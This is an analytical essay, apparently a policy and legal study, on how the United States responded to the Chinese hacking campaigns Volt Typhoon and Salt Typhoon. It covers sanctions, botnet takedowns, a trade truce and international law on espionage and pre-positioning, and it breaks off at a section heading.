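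Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, described the threat differently in an official statement about the advisory. He said that actors affiliated with the Chinese government were positioning themselves in critical infrastructure, including operational technology, "with the aim of disrupting critical functions at a future time of their choosing." The full sentence, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *FBI seizes Integrity Tech tools amid Flax Typhoon advisory*, refers to Chinese government-affiliated actors in general. Butera did not claim that Integrity Tech's clients were preparing disruption. ExecutiveGov presents the remark as an official's view of the threat, but places it in the middle of a summary of the Integrity Tech findings, where a hurried reader could easily mistake it for one of them.

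The public evidence about infrastructure is limited. One of the seized tools, MicroScan, tests networks for more than a thousand known weaknesses. Between April and December 2022, its users scanned a power company in South Carolina, airports in Japan and Poland, and gas and power companies in Taiwan, according to Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks*. The article connects only the scans of two Taiwanese universities to later break-ins. A spy and a saboteur would both run such scans. The interest in power companies makes preparation for sabotage somewhat more likely, but nothing public shows the hackers inside the South Carolina company, let alone near its controls. On this evidence, the advisory describes espionage, and Butera's sentence needs support from other cases, such as Volt Typhoon.

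Shared tools make it even harder to tell what an intrusion is for. Jamison (2026), in *CISA, UK NCSC Warn of China-Linked Covert Cyber Networks in New Advisory*, reports that Volt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon both hide behind networks of hijacked routers and other devices. A defender who traces an intruder to such a network therefore learns little about the intruder's aims. US prosecutors say that Integrity Tech looked for weaknesses that its customers would exploit later, and one of its tools gave those customers remote access to victims' networks. The company may not know what a customer intends, and two customers could want different things from the same victim.

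## How the United States responded to each campaign

US officials have described Volt Typhoon in graver terms than Salt Typhoon, but they have penalized it less. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company over Salt Typhoon. No known US sanction names Volt Typhoon. Its hackers lost little beyond a set of hijacked routers. From late 2025, a trade truce with China led the US to hold back further measures, including some meant to guard against both spying and sabotage.

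### Warnings and a router takedown for Volt Typhoon

The first official response to Volt Typhoon was the joint advisory of May 2023, which described what network owners should look for. It did the hackers no harm beyond some loss of secrecy.

The FBI went further that December, when a court authorized it to clean up the hijacked routers of the KV botnet. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*, most were Cisco and NetGear models so old that their makers no longer issued security updates. The FBI deleted the malware from hundreds of routers and blocked their contact with the devices that controlled the botnet. Restarting a router removed the block, and the hackers could then infect the router again unless its owner secured it.

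The department announced the operation on January 31, 2024. CyberScoop's *U.S. officials warn of dire Chinese cyber threats* reports that Christopher Wray, then the FBI director, testified to a House committee about Chinese hacking that day, alongside the heads of CISA and Cyber Command, the US military's hacking force. In the announcement, Wray called the pre-positioning a threat to Americans' physical safety that the FBI was "not going to tolerate." The department named no defendants and said only that the FBI was still investigating.

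The operation set the hackers back only briefly because Silent Train already existed. According to the headline of DiMolfetta's article, they built it after the crackdown, which makes the operation sound more disruptive than it was. Simmons (2025), in *Reconfiguring U.S. Cyber Strategy in the Wake of Salt Typhoon*, adds that warnings of a rebuilt botnet appeared later in 2024, within a year of the attorney general's claim to have disrupted the group.

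The two governments also discussed Volt Typhoon in Geneva in December 2024. If the United States threatened any consequence there, nobody has reported it.

The Treasury's own statements are the best place to check for sanctions. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) lists its recent penalties for Chinese hacking. They covered a Wuhan company in March 2024 over a group called APT31, a Sichuan company in December 2024 over attacks on firewalls, and Integrity Technology Group on January 3, 2025, over Flax Typhoon. Volt Typhoon is missing. A U.S. Treasury Department statement from March 2025 again cites the Salt Typhoon and Flax Typhoon sanctions as recent steps. The department didn't present these lists as complete, but it would be odd to leave out a sanction over the campaign that officials considered the most dangerous, and nothing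 public points to a later one. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, was therefore too broad when it wrote that Washington had sanctioned companies and individuals accused of involvement with Volt, Salt and Silk Typhoon. (Silk Typhoon is another Chinese group.)

### Sanctions and short-lived rules for Salt Typhoon

On January 17, 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office, the Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, the company it tied directly to the phone hacking. The sanctions froze any property the company had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with it. In the same announcement, the Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a hacker in Shanghai it linked to a breach of its own network.

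The Treasury sanctioned Yin and Sichuan Juxinhe under different parts of the same executive order. It cited Yin for unauthorized access to American computers that threatened national security, and Sichuan Juxinhe for activity with the "purpose or effect of harming" or otherwise compromising the services of computers that support critical infrastructure. The second ground seems better suited to Volt Typhoon than to the company's spying campaign. The Treasury could probably have used either ground against Volt Typhoon, because the hackers gained unauthorized access and, on the US reading, meant to do harm. A lack of legal authority therefore doesn't explain why it sanctioned nobody over Volt Typhoon.

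The U.S. Treasury Department says it uses sanctions to change behavior, not to punish. Its sanctions on Sichuan Juxinhe probably did little of either, because the company does not appear to have much ordinary business to lose and the FBI still called the campaign ongoing seven months later. Simmons pointed out in October 2025 that the Treasury had not sanctioned the two other companies that the August advisory named.

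The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, wrote cybersecurity rules for carriers in response to Salt Typhoon but voted in November 2025 to roll them back, according to Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025). The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had already criticized the rules. He preferred to look for dangerous equipment and set up a national security council inside the commission to do so. The FCC also barred testing laboratories controlled by foreign adversaries from vetting devices and took action against AT&T over poor data security. These steps may keep some bad hardware out, but they don't replace a general duty on carriers to secure the routers they already have. That duty matters because cost is the main reason carriers have been slow to secure old networks, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *US Congress email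 breach linked to China's 'Salt Typhoon' spy campaign* (Singh, 2026).

Neither Salt Typhoon nor Volt Typhoon has led to a public indictment. In March 2025, prosecutors charged twelve Chinese nationals with hacking in other cases. According to the U.S. Justice Department, one of the indictments charges eight employees of the hacking contractor i-Soon and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, who allegedly broke into email accounts, phones, servers and websites from about 2016 to 2023. The Cipher Brief connects the accused to Silk Typhoon.

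| Measure | Volt Typhoon | Salt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|
| **Public attribution** | Joint advisories in May 2023 and February 2024 | Official statements from late 2024 (The Cipher Brief); joint advisory naming three companies in August 2025 |
| **Sanctions** | None known | Sichuan Juxinhe, January 17, 2025 (U.S. Treasury Department) |
| **Indictments** | None public | None public |
| **Court-authorized takedown** | KV botnet, December 2023 (U.S. Justice Department) | None public |
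| **Telecom regulation** | None known | FCC rules, rolled back in November 2025 (Axios) |
| **Diplomacy** | Main subject of the Geneva talks, December 2024 | Also came up in Geneva |
| **Offensive reply** | Officials called for one; none confirmed | Officials and senators called for one; none confirmed |

A covert cyber operation might never become public, so the last row shows only what the government has admitted.

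### The trade truce

Current and former officials told the Financial Times that Washington had "put on hold" a plan to sanction China's Ministry of State Security itself over Salt Typhoon, to avoid endangering a trade truce, the newspaper reported on December 3, 2025. According to Firstpost, the plan also covered contractors that the ministry allegedly used. Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to the truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, and China had promised to delay export restrictions on rare earths, minerals that manufacturers of advanced technology need and whose supply China dominates. NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025), which relays the Financial Times report, adds that the administration would not impose major new export controls on China either.

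Many outlets repeated this story, but it still rests on one newspaper's report, which cited unnamed officials. The Treasury declined to comment to Axios. A US official told Axios that the administration wanted good trade relations "without compromising on our national and economic security," which neither confirms nor denies the report.

Separate Reuters reporting supports this account. Alper (2026), in *Trump pauses China tech curbs ahead of Xi summit*, reported that the administration had also shelved a ban on China Telecom's US operations and limits on Chinese equipment in American data centers. It had put on hold proposed bans on TP-Link routers and on the US internet businesses of China Unicom and China Mobile. Two of her sources said officials had designed all the paused measures to keep Beijing from stealing sensitive data and from preparing to sabotage infrastructure.

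Alper's sources also described delays that began before the truce. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible, had stalled the measures through much of 2025, saying he needed agreement from the White House and the commerce secretary. After the truce, managers told the office that polices foreign technology threats to "focus on Iran and Russia," and in January 2026 the department removed the office's head. The department said it was still actively using its powers against such risks.

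Just Security's *America's Cyber Retreat Is Undermining Indo-Pacific Security* argues that shelving the sanctions sent the wrong message to Beijing and to the Asian allies that Chinese hackers also target. Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies was less critical. He told Axios that earlier administrations had also softened their tone and actions toward China during economic talks, and that indictments, visa restrictions and offensive cyber operations were still available. In his view, the decision would be regrettable if it became more than a short-term tactic.

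Axios overstated its case when it wrote that the administration had not publicly responded to any of China's recent hacks of government agencies. The hacks it listed included the Treasury breach, and the March 2025 indictments named hackers from the group that The Cipher Brief ties to that breach. The August 2025 advisory was also a public response to Salt Typhoon, although it imposed no penalty.

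### What followed in 2026

In March 2026 the White House published a National Cyber Strategy that promised to make hacking the United States painful enough that attackers would stop. In *Cyber Redlines and China*, an op-ed from the Institute for Security and Technology, Vish (2026) called it more "rhetorically ferocious" than any earlier strategy. Trump met Xi in Beijing that May. In June, Reuters reported that the administration had held off blacklisting more than 100 Chinese companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions. A government committee had approved those companies for the blacklist the year before. In *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Global Times welcomed the news as a sign of steadier relations.

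In early August, the House Select Committee on China reported that US regulators had denied or revoked the licenses of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom between 2019 and 2022, but never made them remove equipment, leave data centers or cut private network links (summarized in Constantin, 2026, *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says*). The committee counted 143 active network assets belonging to the carriers in American facilities. The FCC can ban a carrier's services, but it has no power over the carrier's hardware, leases or private links.

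The committee also looked at internet routing data from the days when Salt Typhoon became public. China Mobile International's network appeared at least 192 times in routes to the hackers' servers. The committee admits that this isn't definitive, and it does not allege that China Mobile's American staff knew about the campaign. Traffic crosses a large carrier's network for many reasons, so the figure is weak evidence without a count of how often the network appears in routes to ordinary servers. The finding about leftover equipment is better supported, and the carrier bans that the Commerce Department shelved might have partly addressed that problem.

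On August 26 the Justice Department announced that it had seized three web domains belonging to QTFY, a group that builds hacking tools and has Chinese government clients. The same day, the FBI, the NSA and Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force published *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), which attributes QTFY to a Nanjing company founded in 2018. The company employs former Chinese soldiers and has business relationships with units of the Ministry of State Security. One of those units also did business with Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie, a company associated with Salt Typhoon.

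QTFY's two main products were QScan and QTRouter. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable systems and broke into them using a database of more than 200 exploits. It processed over two million tasks on one day in 2024. QTRouter hid its users' traffic behind hijacked devices and commercial relays, much as Volt Typhoon's networks did. Technical traces show that Chinese government staff in several places used it.

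QTFY's record is hard to classify as either espionage or pre-positioning. In 2021 it installed remote-access malware on energy systems in Taiwan. In May 2024 it scanned American power and telecom companies and copied data from more than 300 organizations worldwide, among them US defense contractors, banks and universities. That September it used previously unknown flaws against three Energy Department laboratories, and in February 2026 it targeted a US water district. The agencies don't say what the hackers or their clients wanted from the district. According to the agencies, QTFY also scanned the US Senate's systems in March 2026 and failed to get in, though The Record, a cybersecurity news site, refers to this as an attack.

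The government said the seizure made both tools inoperable, MeriTalk reported, and the attorney general promised to "use every tool we have" against state-sponsored hackers. But Lauryn Williams, a former White House cyber official, said in Semafor's *China intensifies hacking campaign* that the court documents showed China "doubling down" on its strategy. Lawfare, a national security law site, reported that Volt Typhoon's KV botnet ran for about two years before its discovery, and that the Flax Typhoon botnet ran for more than four before the FBI took it down. An operation that lasts several years may already have been worth the effort by the time it is taken down. The Justice Department believes QTFY has supported the Chinese government since at least 2018, though nobody has established how long the two seized tools existed.

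Trump and Xi met again in September 2026 and agreed to a dialogue on AI. In October, the United States seized Integrity Tech's domains, which Cybernews' *US targets alleged China-linked hacking network with domain seizures* describes as the second public move against that company's infrastructure. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed hacking and wanted to address such risks with the United States.

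### Lonergan and Poznansky's case for two responses

*A Tale of Two Typhoons* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2025), an early 2025 War on the Rocks article by two political scientists, makes the clearest argument for treating the campaigns differently. It criticizes American policymakers for treating them as interchangeable and trying to deter both.

Lonergan and Poznansky base their argument on when each operation benefits the attacker. Stolen phone records are useful to a spy as soon as they arrive. China already has the Salt Typhoon data and is probably using it, so a threat could at best deter the next theft, and Lonergan and Poznansky doubt that it would. Spies work in secret, which makes them harder to deter. The information is also so valuable to China that the United States would have to threaten severe retaliation, and China might not believe that the United States would risk the resulting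 escalation.

Lonergan and Poznansky also argue from custom. States reluctantly accept spying for national security because they all do it. When China stole the records of millions of federal employees from the Office of Personnel Management in 2015, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." China is unlikely to stop spying when it sees the United States doing the same. Lonergan and Poznansky also point to the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies entered several US agencies through a software supplier. The United States responded with public blame, indictments and sanctions, and it isn't clear that Moscow changed its behavior. They conclude that the United States should answer espionage with counterintelligence and defense, which means finding the intruders, removing them, rebuilding weak equipment and working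 out what China will want to know next.

Volt Typhoon differs from Salt Typhoon because the harm has not happened yet. China gains little from its access to systems such as water pumps until it disrupts them, so the United States still has time to influence whether it does. Since China would probably use the access only in a crisis or a war, Lonergan and Poznansky want the United States to concentrate on deterring war. They note that Russia also had access to American power, water and aviation networks in 2018 and apparently never used it, even after invading Ukraine in 2022.

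If war came anyway, they would separate two kinds of target, using terms from nuclear strategy. Counterforce attacks hit military bases and the systems that help forces mobilize. If Xi had already decided to fight the United States over Taiwan, little could deter him from attacking those, because he would want to slow American forces. It would therefore make sense to prepare by removing the hackers and keeping backup systems. Countervalue attacks hit civilians to spread disruption and pressure their government. These might be deterrable, partly because they could unite Americans behind the war. The United States could also threaten equivalent disruption in China, or threaten something Chinese leaders value more, such as their control over the information that enters the country. For either threat to work, the United States would have to convince China beforehand that it could carry it out,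 which is hard to do without exposing secret access.

The claim that sanctions rarely outweigh a major intelligence gain from espionage is persuasive, but SolarWinds is weak evidence for it because nobody knows what Russia would have done without the penalties. The record after the 2015 breach is a little more useful. President Obama chose diplomacy, and Chinese hacking subsided for a while. But Simmons observes that the lull coincided with a planned reorganization of the Chinese army's hackers, and by 2017 their operations had increased again, so the resulting agreement may have achieved very little.

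Their treatment of Volt Typhoon has a larger gap. They explain how to deter China from using its access, but not how to stop it from gaining access. They also assume that the access is valuable mainly for later use. If the American delegates in Geneva understood their Chinese counterparts correctly, China is already using the access to discourage American support for Taiwan. In that case, pre-positioning also benefits China immediately by creating fear, and China keeps that benefit in peacetime if the pre-positioning goes unpunished.

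A utility is also harder to classify as a military or civilian target than a missile silo is. If a water company supplies both a naval base and the town around it, an attack on its pumps is both counterforce and countervalue. Backup systems at the base would help the navy, but the town would still depend on deterrence for protection.

### Costs for both, restraint, or a red line

Mike Waltz, who became the first national security adviser of Trump's second term, wanted to punish both kinds of hacking. In a CBS interview in December 2024, he called for a stronger offensive approach against those who steal American data and spy on Americans, and against Volt Typhoon, which he said was "putting cyber time bombs on our infrastructure." Lonergan and Poznansky write that Jake Sullivan, his predecessor under President Biden, reasoned similarly.

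Rob Joyce put the case against Volt Typhoon more sharply to a House committee in March 2025. He said the country would respond if Chinese agents had placed Semtex, a plastic explosive, in American ports and on pipelines, and he thought the hackers had in effect done the same. The comparison conveys the intent officials see in the campaign, but a planted bomb is clearly meant for sabotage, whereas passwords stolen from a port could be meant for spying. Laura Galante, a former intelligence official, told the same hearing that the United States should link hacking to other punitive measures against China. The administration did nearly the opposite that winter, when it reportedly withheld a punishment for hacking to protect a trade deal.

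Simmons proposes limiting that discretion by having Congress set thresholds for disrupting infrastructure and for compromising sensitive national security data, above which the president would have to respond in proportion. The idea comes from Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, who argued that a threat is more believable when the person making it cannot back out. Such a law could have prevented the White House from dropping the matter in December 2025. It would also oblige the president to retaliate for ordinary spying, even when keeping quiet might protect a valuable American source inside China. Simmons recognizes part of this problem, since he warns that an offensive operation exposes the flaw it exploits. He also thinks American networks need better protection before threats to hack China would be convincing.

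The Strategist's *Defence, not more assertive cyber activity, is the right response* objects on different grounds, arguing that constant American hacking of foreign networks makes large intrusions seem normal. It considers escalation toward war a smaller danger than China and other governments concluding that such operations are acceptable. The article therefore calls for tighter security standards for telecom providers and, in some sectors, more legal liability for software companies. It concedes that American restraint would probably not change China's behavior soon. That makes its claim about norms hard to test, but its recommendations on defense would be sensible even if the claim were wrong.

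Vish's proposal best fits the distinction between the campaigns. She wants the United States to declare that it will no longer tolerate access to systems that have no espionage value, where access is useful only for harming civilians. Washington could then respond to the hackers' presence alone, without having to prove their intent. It could use measures that are visible and easy to reverse, such as stricter enforcement of the ban on goods made with Uyghur forced labor, or more seizures of sanctioned oil on its way to China.

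Vish's rule would work well for a small water utility. But Volt Typhoon also broke into communications companies, defense contractors and universities, which a spy would also want to enter, so many of its known victims fall outside the rule. Someone would also have to decide that a system had no espionage value, and China would dispute that decision. Vish thinks carrying out threats is the harder problem. In 2021 Biden threatened Russia with consequences if it kept sheltering ransomware gangs, then turned to the war in Ukraine and never carried out the threat. The penalties she proposes involve trade, so the truce that reportedly stopped the Salt Typhoon sanctions would obstruct them too.

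### Purpose, opportunity and trade

The distinction between espionage and pre-positioning explains much of what officials said and the emphasis on Volt Typhoon in Geneva, but it explains the penalties poorly. By Lonergan and Poznansky's reasoning, the government had little to gain from sanctions over Salt Typhoon. If it had penalized the campaigns according to how dangerous it said they were, it would have imposed sanctions over Volt Typhoon first.

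Whether investigators could name a company or seize a botnet explains the penalties better than whether a campaign was espionage or preparation for sabotage. Volt Typhoon's botnet included hundreds of routers in the United States, where a court could authorize the FBI to act, but officials have not publicly named a company behind the group. For Salt Typhoon, officials had a company to sanction, but the August 2025 advisory reported no publicly known botnet. For Flax Typhoon, they had both. The U.S. Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China* describes the September 2024 takedown of the group's botnet of more than 200,000 devices, and the Treasury sanctioned the company, Integrity Tech, less than four months later. Flax Typhoon received both penalties even though most of its publicly known activity is espionage.

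Three cases are a small sample, and the US government partly chooses whether to name a company. US agencies may know more about who runs Volt Typhoon than they are willing to reveal. Timing could also have mattered, since the Treasury announced the Salt Typhoon sanctions in the last days of an administration that would not have to manage the consequences with Beijing.

The Busan trade truce can't explain why Volt Typhoon escaped sanctions, because the campaign had been public for more than two years by then. The truce did halt planned sanctions on the Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon. Salt Typhoon had already drawn the heavier penalty, although officials considered Volt Typhoon graver, and the new sanctions would have widened that gap.

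It explains much of the inaction that followed, but it did not stop every measure. Besides the domain seizures, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies in October 2026 in connection with a former Google engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, as ETV Bharat's *Beijing Blasts US Sanctions On 5 Chinese Firms Tied To Ex-Google Engineer* (2026) reports. The measures that went ahead took a few domains from Beijing and hurt a handful of companies. The shelved ones would have hit China's main civilian intelligence agency, its state telecom carriers and more than 100 companies on the planned blacklist. Whether a measure went ahead seems to have depended more on how much it would anger China than on whether it responded to spying or to preparation for sabotage.

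Limited capacity explains some of the rest. CISA lost more than a third of its staff in 2025 and spent the year without a confirmed director, according to Axios. The Commerce Department was already stalling before the truce. The FCC's rollback stemmed more from Carr's objections to the rules than from any of this, and it weakened defenses that Lonergan and Poznansky, like their critics, want to strengthen.

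## What international law and states' own conduct say about the difference

The United States did not have to show that China had broken international law before it sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe or cleaned up hijacked routers on American soil, because governments are generally free to take unfriendly but lawful steps. If China violated a legal duty, the United States could go further and take countermeasures, such as disabling the hackers' servers in China. Countermeasures are proportionate acts that would normally be unlawful, taken to make the other state comply. If China carried out an armed attack, the United States could use force.

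*Cyber Red Flags*, a study by the European think tank interface, ranks Volt Typhoon as more aggressive than political espionage but short of armed conflict. Few legal rules were written for operations that fall between the two.

### Spying without a rulebook

No treaty bans peacetime espionage as such. Countries punish foreign spies under their own criminal laws, but they also spy on other countries. A ban could still exist in customary international law, which arises when states generally behave in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. The grudging acceptance of spying that Lonergan and Poznansky describe counts against such a ban, but it doesn't give states a legal right to spy.

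For hacking, lawyers usually start with the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a set of rules and commentary by experts whom the CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research center in Estonia, brought together. The manual isn't binding, because only states make international law. But Schmitt and Pakkam (2024), in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, find that governments tend to rely on it when they publish their own positions. (Schmitt edited the manual.)

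CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* quotes rule 32 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, under which spying by computer "does not per se violate international law," although the method might. If hackers crash a hospital's computers while copying its files, their intent to spy doesn't excuse the damage.

No rule of international law specifically covers pre-positioning, so lawyers have to test it, as they do espionage, against general rules on sovereignty, intervention and force. In *Nation-States and Their Cyber Operations in Planting of Malware in Other Countries*, Chung (2018) asked whether a state may plant dormant malware in another state's infrastructure and found the question unsettled.

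### Whether entry alone violates sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's exclusive right to exercise government power on its own territory. Rule 4 of the Tallinn Manual forbids cyber operations that violate it. The Hoover Institution's *“Defend Forward” and Sovereignty* calls this rule banal on its own, and its effect does depend almost entirely on what counts as a violation. States hold three views on that question. *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (Terry 2024) sets them out and argues for the strictest.

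| View of sovereignty | Supporters | Salt Typhoon | Volt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A principle behind other rules, which a state cannot violate separately | Britain | No violation on this ground | No violation on this ground |
| A rule, but remote hacking violates it only by causing harmful effects | Most of the Tallinn experts, the United States, Germany, the Netherlands, Canada, the Czech Republic | Probably no violation, because phone service kept running | Probably no violation, because no outage is known |
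| A rule that hackers violate by entering a system without permission | The African Union, France, Iran | Violation | Violation |

Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon have the same legal status under each view of sovereignty. The disagreement is over whether both are unlawful, so it doesn't help distinguish spying from preparation for sabotage.

Terry argues that ordinary sovereignty law has never required damage for a violation. A foreign aircraft violates a country's airspace merely by flying through it. When a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in 2023, American officials called it a clear violation of sovereignty and international law without claiming that it had harmed anything. He sees no reason to treat hacking more leniently unless states have agreed on an exception. Such agreement is hard to find given the African Union's 2024 statement, which represents 55 countries.

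The United States takes a different position. In a 2016 speech cited in Visek's *International Law and Cyberspace* (2024), Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that remote operations on devices in another country were not automatically unlawful, particularly if they had little or no effect there. One argument for this view is that the internet's design makes some encroachment on other countries unavoidable. Even opening a foreign web page makes a server abroad do something. Activity on foreign soil is therefore too common to be the test, so Terry's argument has to depend on the lack of permission. That seems workable for stolen passwords, since using one is clearly unauthorized.

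Terry also cites China and Russia as support, because both objected to a cybercrime treaty that sometimes allows one state to access data in another without that state's consent. If he is right, both Typhoon campaigns were unlawful under China's own view of the law. But he infers that view from a dispute about police powers, and a government can object to a treaty for many reasons.

States' behavior is hard to interpret because so much of it is secret. Terry cites research finding that no state accused of violating another's sovereignty has claimed a right to do so, which suggests that states don't think they have one. By contrast, CCDCOE's *Cyber operation against the power grid* infers that no special ban on intrusions into critical infrastructure seems to have formed, because they are frequent and victim governments have seldom condemned them specifically. Both inferences are weak, because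 a government may stay quiet to protect its own operations or to hide how much it knows.

Part of Terry's reasoning even makes espionage look worse than pre-positioning. He says that copying data from a foreign server is an exercise of government power because the country's own police would often need a court order to obtain it. This argument fits Salt Typhoon well, since the hackers entered the systems that carriers use for court-approved wiretaps. It fits less well when intruders only keep access to a water company's systems.

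### Coercion and force

The rule against intervention forbids a state from coercing another over matters the other is free to decide for itself, such as its foreign policy. Spying doesn't violate this rule, even if the spies crack passwords, because it doesn't force anyone to do anything. For the same reason, Volt Typhoon's hidden access didn't violate the rule as long as it was undiscovered.

The Geneva remarks could change this if they were meant to pressure the United States over its Taiwan policy. Under the Tallinn approach, a coercive operation can break the rule even if it fails, so it wouldn't matter that Washington kept supporting Taiwan. This is the best legal argument for treating Volt Typhoon more severely than Salt Typhoon. But it rests on an ambiguous remark, and it applies to using the access as leverage, which China may have started only years after the hackers got in. Beijing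 would also reply that Taiwan is an internal affair and that the United States is the one intervening.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force. According to Schmitt and Pakkam, every state that has addressed how the ban applies to cyber operations judges an operation by its consequences. The Dutch government, for example, says that "the effects of the [cyber] operation determine whether the prohibition applies." An operation that causes substantial injury to people or extensive damage to objects clearly counts as a use of force.

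Volt Typhoon falls well below this threshold. In the CCDCOE's power grid scenario, which begins much like Volt Typhoon, a foreign intelligence service secretly gains control of a power company's systems, then cuts electricity to tens of thousands of homes, some for days. The CCDCOE doubts that even this is a use of force, because nobody is hurt and nothing breaks. Australia also counts "reasonably expected" indirect consequences, but a future blackout is hard to call a consequence of the break-in because it would require a second decision by China.

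Self-defense requires even more, because a state may use force only against an armed attack or an imminent one. The traditional test for imminence comes from US Secretary of State Daniel Webster, who wrote after the 19th-century Caroline incident that the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming." A foothold left unused for five years doesn't meet that test.

Iheuwa (2025), in *From Silent Infiltration to Strategic Risk*, considers this a dangerous gap. Most lawyers would call a bomb hidden in a power plant an imminent attack, he writes, but they treat equally dangerous hidden code as mere intrusion. Since an intruder can activate such code within seconds, a victim might never get the warning that the Caroline test assumes. He proposes to treat any intrusion into nuclear command and control, transmission-level power grids or water purification as a prohibited use of force, whatever its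 effects. To guard against mistaken blame, he would require independent technical verification or corroboration by allies.

His rule would at least separate Volt Typhoon from Salt Typhoon, which the existing tests mostly fail to do. But it might not cover the power side of Littleton's small utility, since local distribution is not a transmission-level grid, or the water utility in CISA's advisory, where the hackers aren't known to have entered the control systems themselves. Corroboration would also be harder than it sounds, because although four allied governments joined the 2024 advisory on Volt Typhoon, the findings came from the US agencies' own work.

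Iheuwa's proposal could also have larger consequences than he intends. Most lawyers think a state may use force in self-defense only against the gravest uses of force, while the Pentagon holds that the right potentially applies to any unlawful use of force. Under both Iheuwa's rule and the Pentagon's view, an intruder in a water plant's network could justify a military response. He tries to prevent this by reserving force for clear, verified cases, but other governments would decide for themselves which cases were clear. They could also apply the rule to American hackers.

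### Whether a hidden capability can be a threat

Article 2(4) bans threats of force as well as force itself. Hollis and van Benthem (2021), in *What Would Happen If States Started Looking at Cyber Operations*, argue that lawyers have neglected the ban on threats. A threat counts only if the threatened act would be an unlawful use of force, but it need not be explicit. Russia's troop build-up around Ukraine in December 2021 was threatening even though Moscow denied planning an invasion.

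Ukraine could see those troops, whereas Volt Typhoon's hackers tried to stay hidden. The Tallinn commentary describes an implicit threat as an operation "used to communicate a threat to use force," and people who hide an operation from its target aren't communicating a threat to it. If discovery alone turned hidden access into a threat, whether China had broken the law would depend on whether the victim's security team found the hackers.

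Hollis and van Benthem have a partial answer. Lawyers judge an implied threat by outward signs, without needing proof of what a government privately intended. An international fact-finding mission on the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia listed such signs for military activity: whether a show of force was unusual, suspiciously timed, growing, close to the other side, arranged as it would be for a real clash, and easy to connect to a foreign-policy message. Hollis and van Benthem add that hackers inside a network are already on the victim's territory, unlike warships offshore. They also say that intrusions at water filtration or nuclear power facilities deserve scrutiny even when only a data breach is visible.

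Volt Typhoon shows several of these signs. The hackers entered many organizations and, at some of them, prepared much as they would for a real attack. But the timing doesn't link the intrusions to a particular crisis, since some footholds dated from 2019 or earlier, and because China denied the intrusions, there is no official message to connect them to.

If a Chinese official in Geneva really did link the intrusions to Taiwan, China told the United States about a capability that the United States had already found. That makes the case for an implied threat plausible, but still not strong. Nobody reports that the official said what China would do or under what conditions. The threatened act would also have to amount to force, which is likely for poisoned water or wrecked pumps but doubtful for a short blackout. If China meant to act only in a war over Taiwan, the legality of the threat would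 depend partly on who had started the war and whether China could claim self-defense, and the two governments would not agree on that.

Volt Typhoon's methods create a further difficulty. *Cyber-rattling* (Skingsley, 2024), an article about whether pre-positioning can be a threat of force, defines pre-positioning as installing code on a rival's network for possible hostile use later. But at most known victims, the Volt Typhoon hackers kept stolen passwords and used the victim's own tools. A stolen password can be as dangerous as an implant, though it looks even less like a weapon moved into place.

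States have avoided calling cyber operations a use of force. Delerue (2014), in *Cyber Operations and the Prohibition of the Threat of Force*, wrote that no state had called one a threat or use of force. CCDCOE's *Use of force* adds that, as of 2022, no victim of a non-destructive operation against critical infrastructure had called it a use of force. American officials have compared Volt Typhoon to planted explosives, but there is no public record of the government calling it a threat or use of force. The government may be reluctant to do so because the same claim would apply to American implants.

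### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed on a norm about critical infrastructure, and the General Assembly endorsed the group's report. As worded, the norm mostly does not cover Volt Typhoon's activity.

| Words of the norm | Meaning | Applied to Volt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|
| A state "should not" | A recommendation, since a legal duty would normally say "shall" or "must" | A breach would have political consequences but would not in itself be unlawful |
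| "conduct or knowingly support" | Includes hackers whom a state knowingly helps | Satisfied if the US attribution is right |
| activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" | The act must already break some other rule | Depends on the disputes over sovereignty and intervention |
| that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" | Deliberate harm | Not satisfied, because no damage is known |
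| "or otherwise impairs the use and operation" of it to serve the public | Interference with a service, even without damage | Not satisfied, because no interruption is known |

The norm is about providing services to the public, and hidden access does not take any service away from customers who still have running water. A lawyer could argue that the access still impairs the utility itself, because staff can no longer trust their systems and may have to shut some down to remove the intruder.

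In February 2015, months before the experts reported, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told Congress that foreign actors were exploring American infrastructure systems and "developing access" to them for possible disruption. American officials therefore knew about pre-positioning when they agreed to a norm that mentions only damage and impairment. The experts can hardly have overlooked access, but the public record doesn't show why they left it out.

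Vish points out that all UN members, including China, have repeatedly affirmed the norm against harming civilian infrastructure. She wants the United States to declare that holding such infrastructure at risk in peacetime is also destabilizing. This declaration would extend the norm, but it would be more persuasive if the United States had followed the norm itself.

### What the United States has reportedly done

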